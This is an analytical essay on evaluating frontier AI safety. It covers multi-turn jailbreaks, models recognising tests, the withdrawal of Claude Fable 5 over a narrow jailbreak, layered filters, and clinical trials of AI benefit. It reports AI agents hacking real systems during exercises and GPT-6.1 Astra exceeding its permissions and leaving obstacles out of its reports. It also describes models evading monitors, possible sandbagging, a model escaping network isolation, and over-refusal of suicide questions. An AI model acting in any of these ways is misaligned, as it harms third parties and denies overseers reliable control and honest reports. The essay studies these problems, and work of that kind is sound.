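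The largest differences are much too big to be due to chance. Each model had about 97 conversations on average, with nearly five attacks in each. If we cautiously count each conversation as one trial, Gemini's 73% has a margin of error of about 9 points, compared with a rise of 55 points. For models between 11% and 16%, the margin is 6 or 7 points, so the order of the five Claude models in the study means little.

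However, the study doesn't isolate the effect of length. The two tests used different collections of attacks, and Cisco had chosen its prompts partly because they were known to work well. Conversations also give the attacker a chance to adapt. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) compares refusals after a single exchange with refusals during harmful multi-step agent tasks, where nobody rephrases the request after a refusal. Across eight models, the two rates differed by only 6.3 percentage points on average, with four models refusing more in the long tasks and four refusing less. This comparison isn't controlled either, but together the two studies suggest that the attacker's persistence matters more than the number of turns.

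The two rows for Grok show the same model with reasoning on and off. If a company tested it with reasoning on and then turned reasoning off to save money, its results would come from a much safer configuration than the one its customers use.

Conley and Chang tested the models without the instructions and filters that finished products normally have, so the figures don't describe those products. In Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*, Chang says such protections reduce the risk but don't eliminate it. That seems likely, but the study can't show how much they reduce it. Conley and Chang also propose a manual review for any model whose two rates differ by more than 15 points. This would flag Nova 2 Lite, which resisted persistent attackers best of all, so a large gap is a poor guide to which model is dangerous, though it is a good reason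 to run both tests.

### How far test requests resemble real ones

Kaur compared the requests in AdvBench and a similar collection, HarmBench, with 9,089 real chatbot queries from a public collection called LMSYS-Chat-1M. Kaur measured similarity in two ways, by comparing words and by using a neural network to compare meaning. Benchmark requests scored 0.18 and 0.19 on these measures when compared with one another, but only about 0.06 on either when compared with real queries. By two further measures, the benchmarks were at least as far from each other as from the real queries, so a developer whose model passes both can't assume that they cover what users will ask.

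Most people ask chatbots for nothing harmful, so a collection of harmful requests ought to look different from ordinary traffic. The difference is therefore less damaging to the benchmarks than it first appears. It matters more whether the benchmarks resemble the small part of the traffic in which people are seeking something dangerous. Kaur did not measure this and knows of no large public collection of real attacks that would make it possible. Kaur thinks building one is more urgent than making the existing benchmarks bigger. The comparison does show that a benchmark result should not be read as the harm rate across all of a service's traffic.

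A model may also have learned to refuse particular wordings without recognising the harm in the request. Attackers have got round refusals by putting a request in the past tense, translating it, encoding it or turning it into role-play. Kaur suggests that developers report how consistently a model responds to different versions of the same request, and how much more often new kinds of attack succeed than familiar ones. These figures would give some indication of how a model will handle requests nobody has thought of, but only if the new attacks in the test are as inventive as those attackers use.

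### Models that recognise tests

A model that detects it is being tested may behave differently than it would in deployment, even if the test requests exactly match real ones. It might deliberately underperform on a test of ability, or behave unusually well on a test of conduct.

The simplest way to measure recognition is to count how often the model mentions in its chain of thought that it may be in a test. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that this rate rose from 2% to 20.6% during one training run. But a model may mention tests less often without being any worse at recognizing them. In tests for sabotage of AI safety research, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 36.3% of cases when it reasoned before answering, and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%. When the testers asked the models to tell such tests from harmless real use, however, the Opus model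 was 2–3% more accurate in some settings.

Researchers can also look for internal activity that represents being in a test, suppress it, and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes such experiments. Researchers don't have to rely on what the model writes to find this activity, but they may miss part of it or suppress something else along with it. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* still lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

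If a model recognises that it is being tested, the result may be wrong in either direction. When Anthropic updated Petri, its tool for automated tests of model behaviour, in January 2026, it warned that a model may act more cautiously in a test than in real use, so that the test overestimates its safety. Siren has since produced some evidence for the opposite. According to *Anthropic создала ловушку для ИИ-моделей и проверила, будут ли те нарушать запреты* (2026), a Russian news report, Oscar O'Rahilly of Anthropic said that Claude may keep to its limits better when it believes a situation is real. This is plausible for a model that treats a test as a puzzle in which breaking rules hurts nobody. Such behaviour would be reassuring if models could reliably tell when a situation is real.

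Test results do not always carry over to the place of use. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which testers told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access. But a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet, and they broke into real organisations' systems. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reports that in the earliest case, from January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked a stranger's machine, gained administrator access and viewed someone's personal information. The model considered in only 1% of its reasoning passages that the machine might belong to an unrelated third party.

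When Anthropic questioned the model afterwards, the model described the machine as a target built for the exercise 79% of the time and as a real machine that was part of the exercise the other 21%. So a developer can't dismiss bad conduct in a test by saying the model thought nothing was real. The model may make the same mistake after release, for example when a user tells it that a live network is a training exercise.

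### Anthropic's advice on safety tests

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026) gives recommendations based on the company's own experience. It explains that when Anthropic calls a model safer than its predecessor, the company means that the model scored better on a set of tests somebody built. The paper defines a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm. The harm may be something the user wants, such as instructions for self-harm, or it may be accidental, as when someone asks for the right dose of a drug and gets a wrong answer.

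Anthropic wants testers to decide what they are measuring before they start, and to choose a measure that fits. Refusal rates are often a poor choice. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports Anthropic's example of a model that refuses every question about suicide, which would get an excellent score but fail the people who most need its help. Anthropic therefore recommends counting refusals of harmless requests as well as compliance with harmful ones. It also warns that small choices, such as whether questions are multiple-choice and how the options are ordered, can change the results.

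Business Standard reports that Anthropic tests how a model handles conversations by having another AI model play the user and respond to its answers. In one example, a user asks for help finding a financially secure partner for a recently widowed relative, and only the conversation as a whole suggests a romance scam. The tested model fails if it gives an inappropriate answer at any point.

Simulated conversations catch failures that a list of separate questions would miss, but the score depends on their length. If a model has an independent 1% chance of giving a bad answer at each turn, it fails in about 5% of five-turn conversations and 18% of twenty-turn ones. To predict the failure rate in use, testers therefore need simulated conversations about as long as real ones. They also have to assume that the simulated user behaves like a real one. An AI model playing a scammer may be more polite,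 less patient or less cunning than a real scammer.

Anthropic separates observational tests, which record how a model behaves, from causal tests, which measure whether a particular change altered its behaviour. If a developer changes both the training and the standing instructions, and the new model scores better than the old one, an observational test can't show which change was responsible. If it was the instructions, a customer who uses different ones may get none of the improvement.

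Anthropic also recommends using fresh test questions to avoid contamination and checking AI graders against human experts. A grader may pass an answer because it contains a warning and miss the harmful information next to it. Following all these recommendations would remove several causes of misleading scores, but a developer would still have to show that its test conversations resemble those of its users.

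### Whether safety belongs to a model at all

In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that no one can say whether a model is safe without specifying the setting in which it is used. One of their examples is phishing, in which criminals send emails that trick people into giving away passwords. The text of such an email may be no different from ordinary marketing. The harm lies in the link or attachment, which the criminal adds without the model's involvement. Making the model refuse to write such text would block a great deal of legitimate work, and Narayanan and Kapoor think defences where the attack arrives, such as email filters, are more promising.

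On this view, the chance of harm depends on the setting c as well as the input x, so the h(x) used above should be h(x, c). A test measures it in one setting. If this view is right, a developer that reports a single harm rate for a model has left out how the rate varies between settings, and more testing in the same setting will not show this.

People usually reply that some abilities are dangerous in most settings. A model that writes a phishing email needs a criminal to carry out the rest of the attack, but one that can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems by itself needs much less help. A developer can't list every setting where someone might use such a model but can reasonably expect many of them to be dangerous.

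Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a case that supports both sides. AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. Its abilities were enough to cause trouble even in a government institute's safety test, where one would expect more care than in most places of use. But the test setting also made the trouble possible, because AISI had deliberately given the model internet access and the cyber safeguards were off. AISI no longer provides internet access as standard.

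Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest for refusal rates and other measures of behavior, which can change greatly with one setting or one sentence of instructions. It is weaker for demonstrated abilities, because attackers choose how they use the model. If testers get a model to build a working exploit with ordinary tools, anyone who can obtain the same tools and the same access can probably do the same. The developer can deny attackers that access, for example by filtering requests, but it can't assume they will use the model in a way that makes it less capable.

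### Tests that come closer to use

Developers can build tests from their users' recorded conversations with an existing model. They remove anything that identifies the user, delete the model's last reply and have the new model write a replacement. The test then has the real mix of topics, languages and lengths, and fewer of the artificial details that would mark it as a test.

When a new model is tested by replaying recorded conversations, the earlier replies in each conversation come from the old model, and users might have responded differently to the new one. Tasks that use tools are also hard to replay, because websites and files have changed since. The recordings can't show what people will do with abilities the old model lacked, and those are often the main concern in a release decision. Outside evaluators rarely have the recordings, so they can't easily check the result.

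Developers also have to find the harmful conversations among the harmless ones. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude judges the safety of each conversation right after responding. With a false-positive rate of 1%, it flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger but more expensive classifier flags as potentially harmful. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is harmful and the classifier is always right. Among a million conversations, the method would flag 780 harmful ones and about 10,000 harmless ones, so someone would have to sort through the results before using them as a test. The test would also lack the 220 harmful conversations the method missed. This gap is serious because Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not found, and a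 test built from those methods' findings would have left it out.

Where recordings don't exist, people who deal with the harm can help write the test. Mai, Gausen and colleagues worked with law enforcement and policy experts on the conversations in *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026), which cover romance scams, identity theft and criminals who impersonate a chief executive. Such tests probably reflect how criminals worked in cases investigators know about. They may be less realistic about criminals who haven't been caught, or methods that become practical only with a better model.

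Some tests are unrealistic on purpose. In a 2025 exercise, Anthropic put models into difficult simulated situations. It said the aim was to see the most concerning actions they might try, not to estimate how likely such situations are in the real world. Making these tests resemble average use would defeat their purpose. A developer can use them to find out what might go wrong, but it needs other evidence to estimate how often it would.

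A field trial avoids most of these problems by studying the system where people will use it. For example, M's developer might give M to the security staff of 20 hospitals for three months, choose 20 similar hospitals at random to go without it, and count how many weaknesses each group repairs. The staff would use their own tools and instructions on their own networks, so the developer would not have to infer hospital results from a simulation.

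Such a trial is slow, and M may have changed by the time it ends. Hospitals that volunteer are probably better organised than those that don't, and their staff may take more care because they know they are being studied. Rare harms would still escape notice. If the staff used M 10,000 times without an accident, the accident rate could still be as high as 0.03% by the rule of three, or higher if the uses within each hospital resembled one another. The developer would also learn very little about misuse, because the trial can't recruit the criminals who attack hospital staff.

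## When the capability is present: safeguards, conduct and access

M reached the protected file in 26 of the 40 networks, so its developer can't cite an inability to break into networks as evidence that M is safe. The argument for release now depends on three other claims: that the safeguards stop people from misusing M, that M stays within its instructions, and that only suitable people can use its most dangerous functions.

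The score of 26 supports none of them. The testers used a version without refusal training, and the developer added its filter afterwards, so the score would be the same whether the filter catches every harmful request or none. The testers also told M to break in, so the score doesn't show what M would do if it encountered a locked system during an ordinary task. The score also provides no information about who will hold an account.

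To support the claim about safeguards, the developer needs skilled attackers to try to get past the finished product's protections, and has to count how many legitimate requests those protections block. To support the claim about conduct, testers need tasks in which M could get further by exceeding its permissions, and records of what M does in real work. The claim about access needs evidence about people and accounts, such as how well the developer checks identities, how often thieves take over accounts, and whether anyone reviews what approved users do.

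OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra has separate chapters on resistance to attack, alignment (whether the model acts as people intend), how easily a monitor can catch bad behaviour, and dangerous capabilities. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), for the model's successor, also covers safeguards and internal deployment separately from capability.

### Two filters that each miss 1%

Developers usually combine several safeguards so that one can stop what another misses, an approach known as defence in depth. Suppose M's developer has one filter that checks requests and another that checks answers, and each misses 1% of harmful exchanges in testing. If their failures are independent, both filters miss 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 0.01%, of harmful exchanges, so 100 in a million would get through.

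Without independence, the calculation is

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed).

The second filter's 1% miss rate is an average over all harmful exchanges, but the formula should use its miss rate on the exchanges that got past the first filter, which are probably harder to catch than average. If the second filter misses half of them, 5,000 requests in a million get through. If it misses all of them, 10,000 get through and the second filter adds nothing.

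This can easily happen when both filters learned from the same examples. Say that 0.9% of the harmful requests in the test are of a kind that neither filter has learned to recognise, and that each filter independently misses 0.1% of the rest. Each then misses about 1% overall, as before, but together they miss about 0.9%, which is 90 times the figure for independent filters. Even a weak correlation can raise the joint rate substantially. If p is the rate at which each filter misses and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the joint rate is p² + ρp(1 − p). With p at 1% and ρ at only 0.1, that is 0.11%, eleven times the independent figure.

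Attackers make this worse because they choose what to send. Once they discover the kind of request that neither filter recognises, it may rise from 0.9% to half of all harmful requests, and that half will get through.

A developer can check for this by collecting requests that got past the first filter and running the second filter on them. If the second catches all of 300 such requests, its miss rate on them is probably no more than 1%, and multiplying that by the first filter's 1% miss rate is justified, at least for attacks like those in the test. Similarly, the 8.5% of tricky cyber requests that Astra didn't refuse may also be unusually good at tricking the separate filters, so multiplying 8.5% by the filters' average miss rate could understate how many requests get through.

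### The withdrawal and return of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying model, and Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for defensive computer security. Fable 5 was for general use. Anthropic could not make an inability argument for Fable 5, so it relied on safeguards to keep users from accessing the model's dangerous capabilities.

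The most prominent of these safeguards are classifiers, smaller AI systems that filter requests and answers. Anthropic set them to block many requests that were probably harmless and allow only those that looked clearly safe. It calls this a safety margin and made it much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

Before Fable 5 launched, the US government, AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking its safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that none of them found a universal jailbreak, which is a technique that gets past a model's safeguards and unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. This result is favourable, but the number of hours doesn't show how often the same testers would have broken weaker safeguards.

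Researchers at Amazon then found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws despite the safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The US government learned of their report and, on June 12, three days after the release, sent Anthropic an export-control directive to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the letter came from the Commerce Department. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

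Anthropic complied but objected publicly. It said that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a commercial model, and that the same standard would halt practically all new releases by every frontier developer. But it accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

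Over the next two weeks Anthropic reviewed the report with the government and Amazon, and trained a new filter against the technique. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and the new safeguards. On June 26 the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. On June 30 it lifted the controls, and Fable 5 became available again the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong, but it doesn't give the results of their tests.

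### What the 99% covers

Anthropic says the new filter blocks the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. That figure covers only this technique, not attacks in general, and a filter trained to recognise one technique may do much worse on a variation of it.

Anthropic also doesn't say how many trials it ran or how much they differed. One miss in 200 trials would give a block rate of 99.5%, but the true miss rate could still be above 2%. If the testers mostly repeated the same request on the same piece of software, even thousands of trials would be little evidence of how the filter handles other requests or other software.

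If 1% of attempts succeed, and each attempt is independent, an attacker has an even chance of at least one success in 69 tries. But that many blocked requests from one account should attract attention, and Anthropic says that in the few cases the filter misses, the model may give information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. Much of the filter's protection therefore depends on monitoring. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks, but it has not said how quickly it would notice one. The Amazon case doesn't show this either, because the technique came to light through a researchers' report rather than through Anthropic catching someone misusing it.

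Legitimate users paid for the new filter. It flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic doesn't say how much more often. Without that rate it is hard to judge the 99%, since a filter that blocked everything would score 100%. Small changes matter to someone who uses the model all day. If a programmer sends 50 requests a day and the filter wrongly flags 0.5% of them, it interrupts the work on 22% of days. If the error rate doubles to 1%, it does so on 39% of days. (These rates are invented.)

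To reduce the disruption, Anthropic tells users when the filter has blocked a request and sends the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A programmer who wants an ordinary bug fixed may hardly notice the switch, but a security specialist who needs the newer model's abilities loses more. The withdrawal, by contrast, left everyone without Fable 5 for nearly three weeks.

### Does a bypass matter if other models give the same answer?

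Anthropic's main defence was that the technique gave nobody anything new. The company tried the tasks from the Amazon report on other models and found that many less capable ones, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of how to exploit the single flaw. In its June 12 statement, Anthropic added that the flaws it had seen in a demonstration were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a bypass.

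This argument about marginal risk is a good one for the answers in the Amazon report, because an attacker gains very little from a demonstration if half a dozen other models would write it on request.

The comparison is weaker as an argument about the safeguards. It shows that these answers were available elsewhere, but the government also had reason to ask what else the technique could unlock, since Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5. To find out, testers would have to use the technique on flaws that the weaker models can't find. If the filters still blocked those requests, Anthropic would be right that the technique gets past them only within the safety margin. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos 5, but it doesn't describe a test of this kind.

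The two sides also seem to have disagreed about what the safeguards were supposed to achieve. Anthropic claimed that jailbreaks would either be narrow or take extensive resources to produce, and that monitoring would quickly catch those that worked. It also said that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. One narrow bypass is consistent with this position, though it would have refuted a claim that nobody could get past the safeguards. But many other findings would also be consistent with it, so a developer that makes such a modest claim should say in advance what would count against it.

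Anthropic has begun drafting a common way to judge jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Fortune (2026) describes the plan as a shared scoring system together with a shared playbook for responding. The draft has four criteria:

- capability gain, meaning how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models;
- breadth, or how many different offensive tasks it works for;
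- ease of weaponisation, which is lower if an attacker needs skill and many retries;
- discoverability, which is high if the technique is already circulating online.

By Anthropic's account, the technique from the Amazon report would score low on capability gain. The draft would have helped in June by making the two sides argue about breadth, where there was little evidence. But it doesn't set a score at which a developer should withdraw a model. It also measures gain against the models already available, so the same jailbreak will score lower each time a competitor releases a better model.

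### A model held back for its conduct

The concern in the Fable 5 case was what people might do with the model, whereas OpenAI's concern with GPT-6.1 Astra was how the model itself behaved. On September 28, the company announced that it was holding back the model, which it had planned to release in October 2026. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and authorisation, or on how it reported its work to the user, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

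Filters that look for malicious requests do little about this, because the model may overstep while carrying out a legitimate request. A better capability score would not have helped either. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) reports that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks. Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", meaning giving up when a task gets difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models.

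Suppose an agent gets 1,000 hypothetical tasks. In 100 of them, it meets an obstacle it can overcome with more effort, and in another 100, it meets one it may not get past without permission. The old version overcomes 50 of the first kind of obstacle and oversteps its permissions to get past 2 of the second. The new version overcomes 90 and oversteps in 10. If both versions complete the other 800 tasks and the test counts every finished task as a success, the score rises from 852 to 900, and 8 of the 48 additional successes come from misconduct.

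The example also shows how a low overall rate of misconduct can be misleading. The new version oversteps in 1% of all its tasks, but in 10% of those where it has something to gain by overstepping. A customer whose work involves many locked systems should expect a rate closer to 10%.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) describes three ways of collecting evidence about conduct. The company runs fixed tests for known faults, such as getting round restrictions, misleading users about obstacles, taking destructive actions and obeying unauthorised requests from other AI agents. It also watches for bad behaviour during training and in real use, which covers a wider range of situations than the fixed tests. And it uses AI agents to search for situations in which a model misbehaves.

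Fixed tests are easy to repeat on each new model, but models increasingly recognise them. OpenAI studied models that often engage in "metagaming", roughly, reasoning about the test itself and what its designers want. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. This surprised the company, because one would expect a model to behave better when it thinks it is being checked. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use. The tests are therefore useful for deciding which of two versions behaves better, but less useful for estimating how often either will misbehave after release, which a release decision also needs to take into account.

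Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on November 17. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's findings that the model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. OpenAI also found that it was better at evading a monitor in some tests and showed more signs of recognising tests. Mowshowitz expects alignment tests to become more misleading as models improve, so he reads similar scores as a sign that OpenAI is losing ground.

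I find that plausible but hard to confirm from the scores alone. More notably, poor reporting to the user was one of the two faults that kept GPT-6.1 Astra from release. GPT-6.2 Astra may well have the fault to a lesser degree, or OpenAI may have judged that its other protections were enough. Without a published standard for conduct, outsiders can't tell which.

OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol had become less resistant to jailbreaks, and it adjusted what they refuse. A developer therefore can't assume that an earlier model's refusal rate or capability score applies to a new model.

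Apollo Research will examine OpenAI's evidence about its models' conduct from inside the company. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* lists the four claims it will assess: training did not reward subversion, strong tests and red-teaming do not bring it out, models have not attempted it during internal use, and monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. The second and third claims are that subversion hasn't happened, so they are only as reliable as the monitors' ability to notice it. They therefore depend on the fourth claim, which looks like the weakest because OpenAI had already concluded that it probably could not reliably detect covert sandbagging by GPT-6 Astra. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will look at alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from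 rewards for its actions).

### Access by degrees

Anthropic released the same underlying model to two groups, with different protections for each. OpenAI similarly reserved GPT-6 Astra's most advanced cyber functions for a small group.

| Product | Who can use it | Main protection against misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Selected Glasswing partners | The choice of partners, with fewer filters |
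| Claude Fable 5 | The general public | Filters with a wide safety margin, refusal training, monitoring |
| GPT-6 Astra's most advanced cyber functions | A small group of testers | The choice of testers |
| GPT-6 Astra in general use | OpenAI's customers | Refusal training, filters, account monitoring |

Access was also restricted in finer degrees. In August, OpenAI set stricter security rules for internal work on Astra, including isolated test environments, limited network and tool access, and better protection for the model's weights. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company also planned to give outside testers their own guidance and security measures. After the export controls, Mythos 5's partners regained access in stages, starting with a set of US organisations. Others were to follow as Anthropic and the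 government agreed on them.

Restricting access means the developer has to assess a few organisations instead of millions of strangers, which is usually easier but still has to be done. For example, a general release might reach 10 million people, of whom one in 10,000, or 1,000 people, would try to misuse the model. A restricted release might go to 10,000 accounts at organisations the developer has vetted, where only one account holder in 100,000 has bad intentions, so the expected number of such people is 0.1. But if thieves took over 0.5% of the accounts in a year, they would control 50 accounts, all with fewer filters than the general release. In this example the developer would learn more from the partners' records of stolen passwords than from another round of background checks.

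In its June directive, the government ordered Anthropic to exclude one group of users, and the company had to exclude everyone because it couldn't tell who belonged to that group. A developer can't reliably keep a promise to withhold a model from particular people if it has no way to identify them.

Selecting users carefully also does nothing to keep the model within its instructions. AISI was a highly trustworthy user of Mythos 5, but the model still took actions that affected outsiders during the hacking exercise. For systems that act by themselves, restricted access has to be combined with evidence about conduct.

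### Review before anyone outside has the model

OpenAI's 2025 framework required safeguards for models with High capability before external deployment, but required them during development only for models with Critical capability. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) describes a process that begins earlier and has three stages: research, in which the company trains and tests a model in sandboxes; internal deployment, in which employees use it for practical work; and external deployment. Advancing to the next stage requires a safety review of both the model and the safeguards.

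OpenAI says the July break-in at Hugging Face showed that it should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. It now trains frontier models without live internet access and monitors every internal deployment that uses tools. It also wants safety documents in place before further frontier training, but admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants.

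The most important safeguards change from one stage to the next. During training, OpenAI doesn't yet know how well the model behaves, so it depends mainly on sandboxes and monitoring. Employees then give the model much wider access. ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the same post, mentions the broader internet, the workplace chat service Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure. At that stage, OpenAI relies more on the model's conduct, live monitoring and controls built into its systems.

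A model can pose risks even when only the company's own employees use it. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* points out that employees often work with versions that lack the public product's guardrails, so a malicious insider could do more damage than an ordinary user. Companies also increasingly use models to write the code for building and testing later models, and a model that sabotaged this work might affect its successors without anyone noticing.

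To test containment, OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to reach the live internet, cross security boundaries and contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from. A successful attempt reveals a weakness to repair. A failed attempt is harder to interpret because the models may not have tried their best, which is also a problem with failed capability tests. It would be unwise to rely on these tests alone. In *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Kumari describes how OpenAI also tests its monitors against recorded and simulated incidents, including some in which advanced agents try to evade or disable the monitors.

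OpenAI also prepares for containment to fail. On September 20 a model in training gained limited internet access despite the network isolation, and ITHome reports that the company halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. It has since built a control system that can stop further output from research models within 35 seconds of an order. The system limits how long an incident can continue once someone notices it, so its value still depends on the monitors.

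A model that gets through internal deployment has a record of real work, which is better evidence about its conduct than artificial tests are. That record is much weaker evidence about misuse, because employees rarely try to break the safeguards of a model they use for work, and any who did would not have the same aims or methods as a criminal group. So before external release, the developer needs new tests by people who attack the finished product as an outsider would.

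## Why benefit needs its own evidence

If skilled outsiders attack M's safeguards for a month and fail, and M has kept within its permissions during internal use, the developer has good evidence that releasing M would do little harm. It still has no evidence that the release would do any good, because a product can be both safe and useless. M's score of 26 networks isn't evidence of benefit either. Hospital security staff might well want a system that can find a way through their network, but breaking into simulated networks doesn't show that M would make a real hospital safer.

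### From a discovery to a safer hospital

Say that a hospital lets M search its network for a year, and M finds 100 real weaknesses. The staff have time to check and repair 40 of them. With their old scanning software they would have made 25 equally important repairs, so M adds 15. The hospital also has to pay for M, the staff lose hours to false alarms, and some repairs take computers offline while patients are waiting. (These numbers are invented.)

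This gives a counterpart to the earlier expression for added harm:

net benefit per year = U × (v₁ − v₀) − C − E,

where U is the number of uses, v₁ is the average value of the result when people use the system, v₀ is the value of what they would have had without it, C is the cost to users and E is the cost to everyone else. A capability score is partial evidence about v₁ and no evidence about the other terms.

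| Step from ability to benefit | Study that can test it | How it could fail for M |
|---|---|---|
| The system performs the task | A capability evaluation on realistic tasks | M misses the weaknesses of real networks |
| People use it well | A randomised trial of people working with and without the system | Staff ignore good reports or believe false ones |
| The result replaces something worse | A trial against the best existing alternative that measures the final outcome, such as break-ins | The old scanner would have led to the same repairs |
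| The gain exceeds the costs | Records from whole organisations or markets, covering people who don't use the system | Repairs interrupt care, or other teams have to clean up after mistakes |

Even the first step is often uncertain for general-purpose systems. A developer can test a cancer-scan reader on scans, but a chatbot has no single task to test. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that general capability scores are often only weakly linked to performance on specific real tasks, partly because benchmark tasks rarely resemble what people use the models for.

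### Doctors with a capable assistant

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered clinical questions unaided and with a language model. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with the model. When a physician had been wrong and the model was right, the physician took the correct advice only 64.3% of the time.

Citations made physicians more willing to follow the model, whether or not it was right. When they judged that a cited source supported the model's answer, they adopted correct advice 77% of the time instead of 34%, but they resisted incorrect advice only 35% of the time instead of 92%. (A physician who already liked an answer may have been quicker to see support for it, so the citations may not have caused all of this difference.)

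Whether such trust helps depends on how often the model is right when it disagrees with the physician. Suppose there are 100 disagreements in which either the physician or the model is right, and the physicians always see supporting citations. If the model is right in 80, the physicians gain about 62 correct answers and lose 13. If it is right in only 40, the same habits do more harm than good, because they gain 31 and lose 39.

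Adding a person to a strong AI system can also produce worse results than the system achieves alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, most of which used AI systems older than today's language models. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Where the AI was better than the person, the two together did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone.

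More recent evidence from medicine supports the same conclusion. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, whether it gave the first opinion or the second. But doctors working with the AI were not automatically better than the AI alone. A developer therefore can't predict how well doctors will do with a model from the model's own score, and has to test doctors using the model too.

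### A trial that followed the patients

These studies stop at the diagnosis, but a trial by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, also measured what happened to patients. Between April and July 2025, the researchers studied 103 clinical officers (practitioners with a three-year diploma) at 16 clinics in Kenya. They randomly gave 52 of them a tool in which OpenAI's GPT-4o checked their notes during the consultation and warned them of possible mistakes. The other 51 used the same record system without the tool.

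Experts reviewed 1,000 of the most serious warnings and rated 92% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. But the clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of these cases and partly in another 57.3%. The experts thought the clinician's decision to follow it or not was justified in 28.4% of cases. Even so, the clinicians with AI wrote better notes than those without it, and their odds of recording an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high.

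The main endpoint, treatment failure within 14 days, occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the other (2.0%). After adjusting for differences between clinics and between clinicians, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the odds of failure by 0.77, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.55 to 1.08. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports this as a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. The raw failure rate was slightly higher with AI, but a reader could easily take the reported decrease to mean that it was lower.

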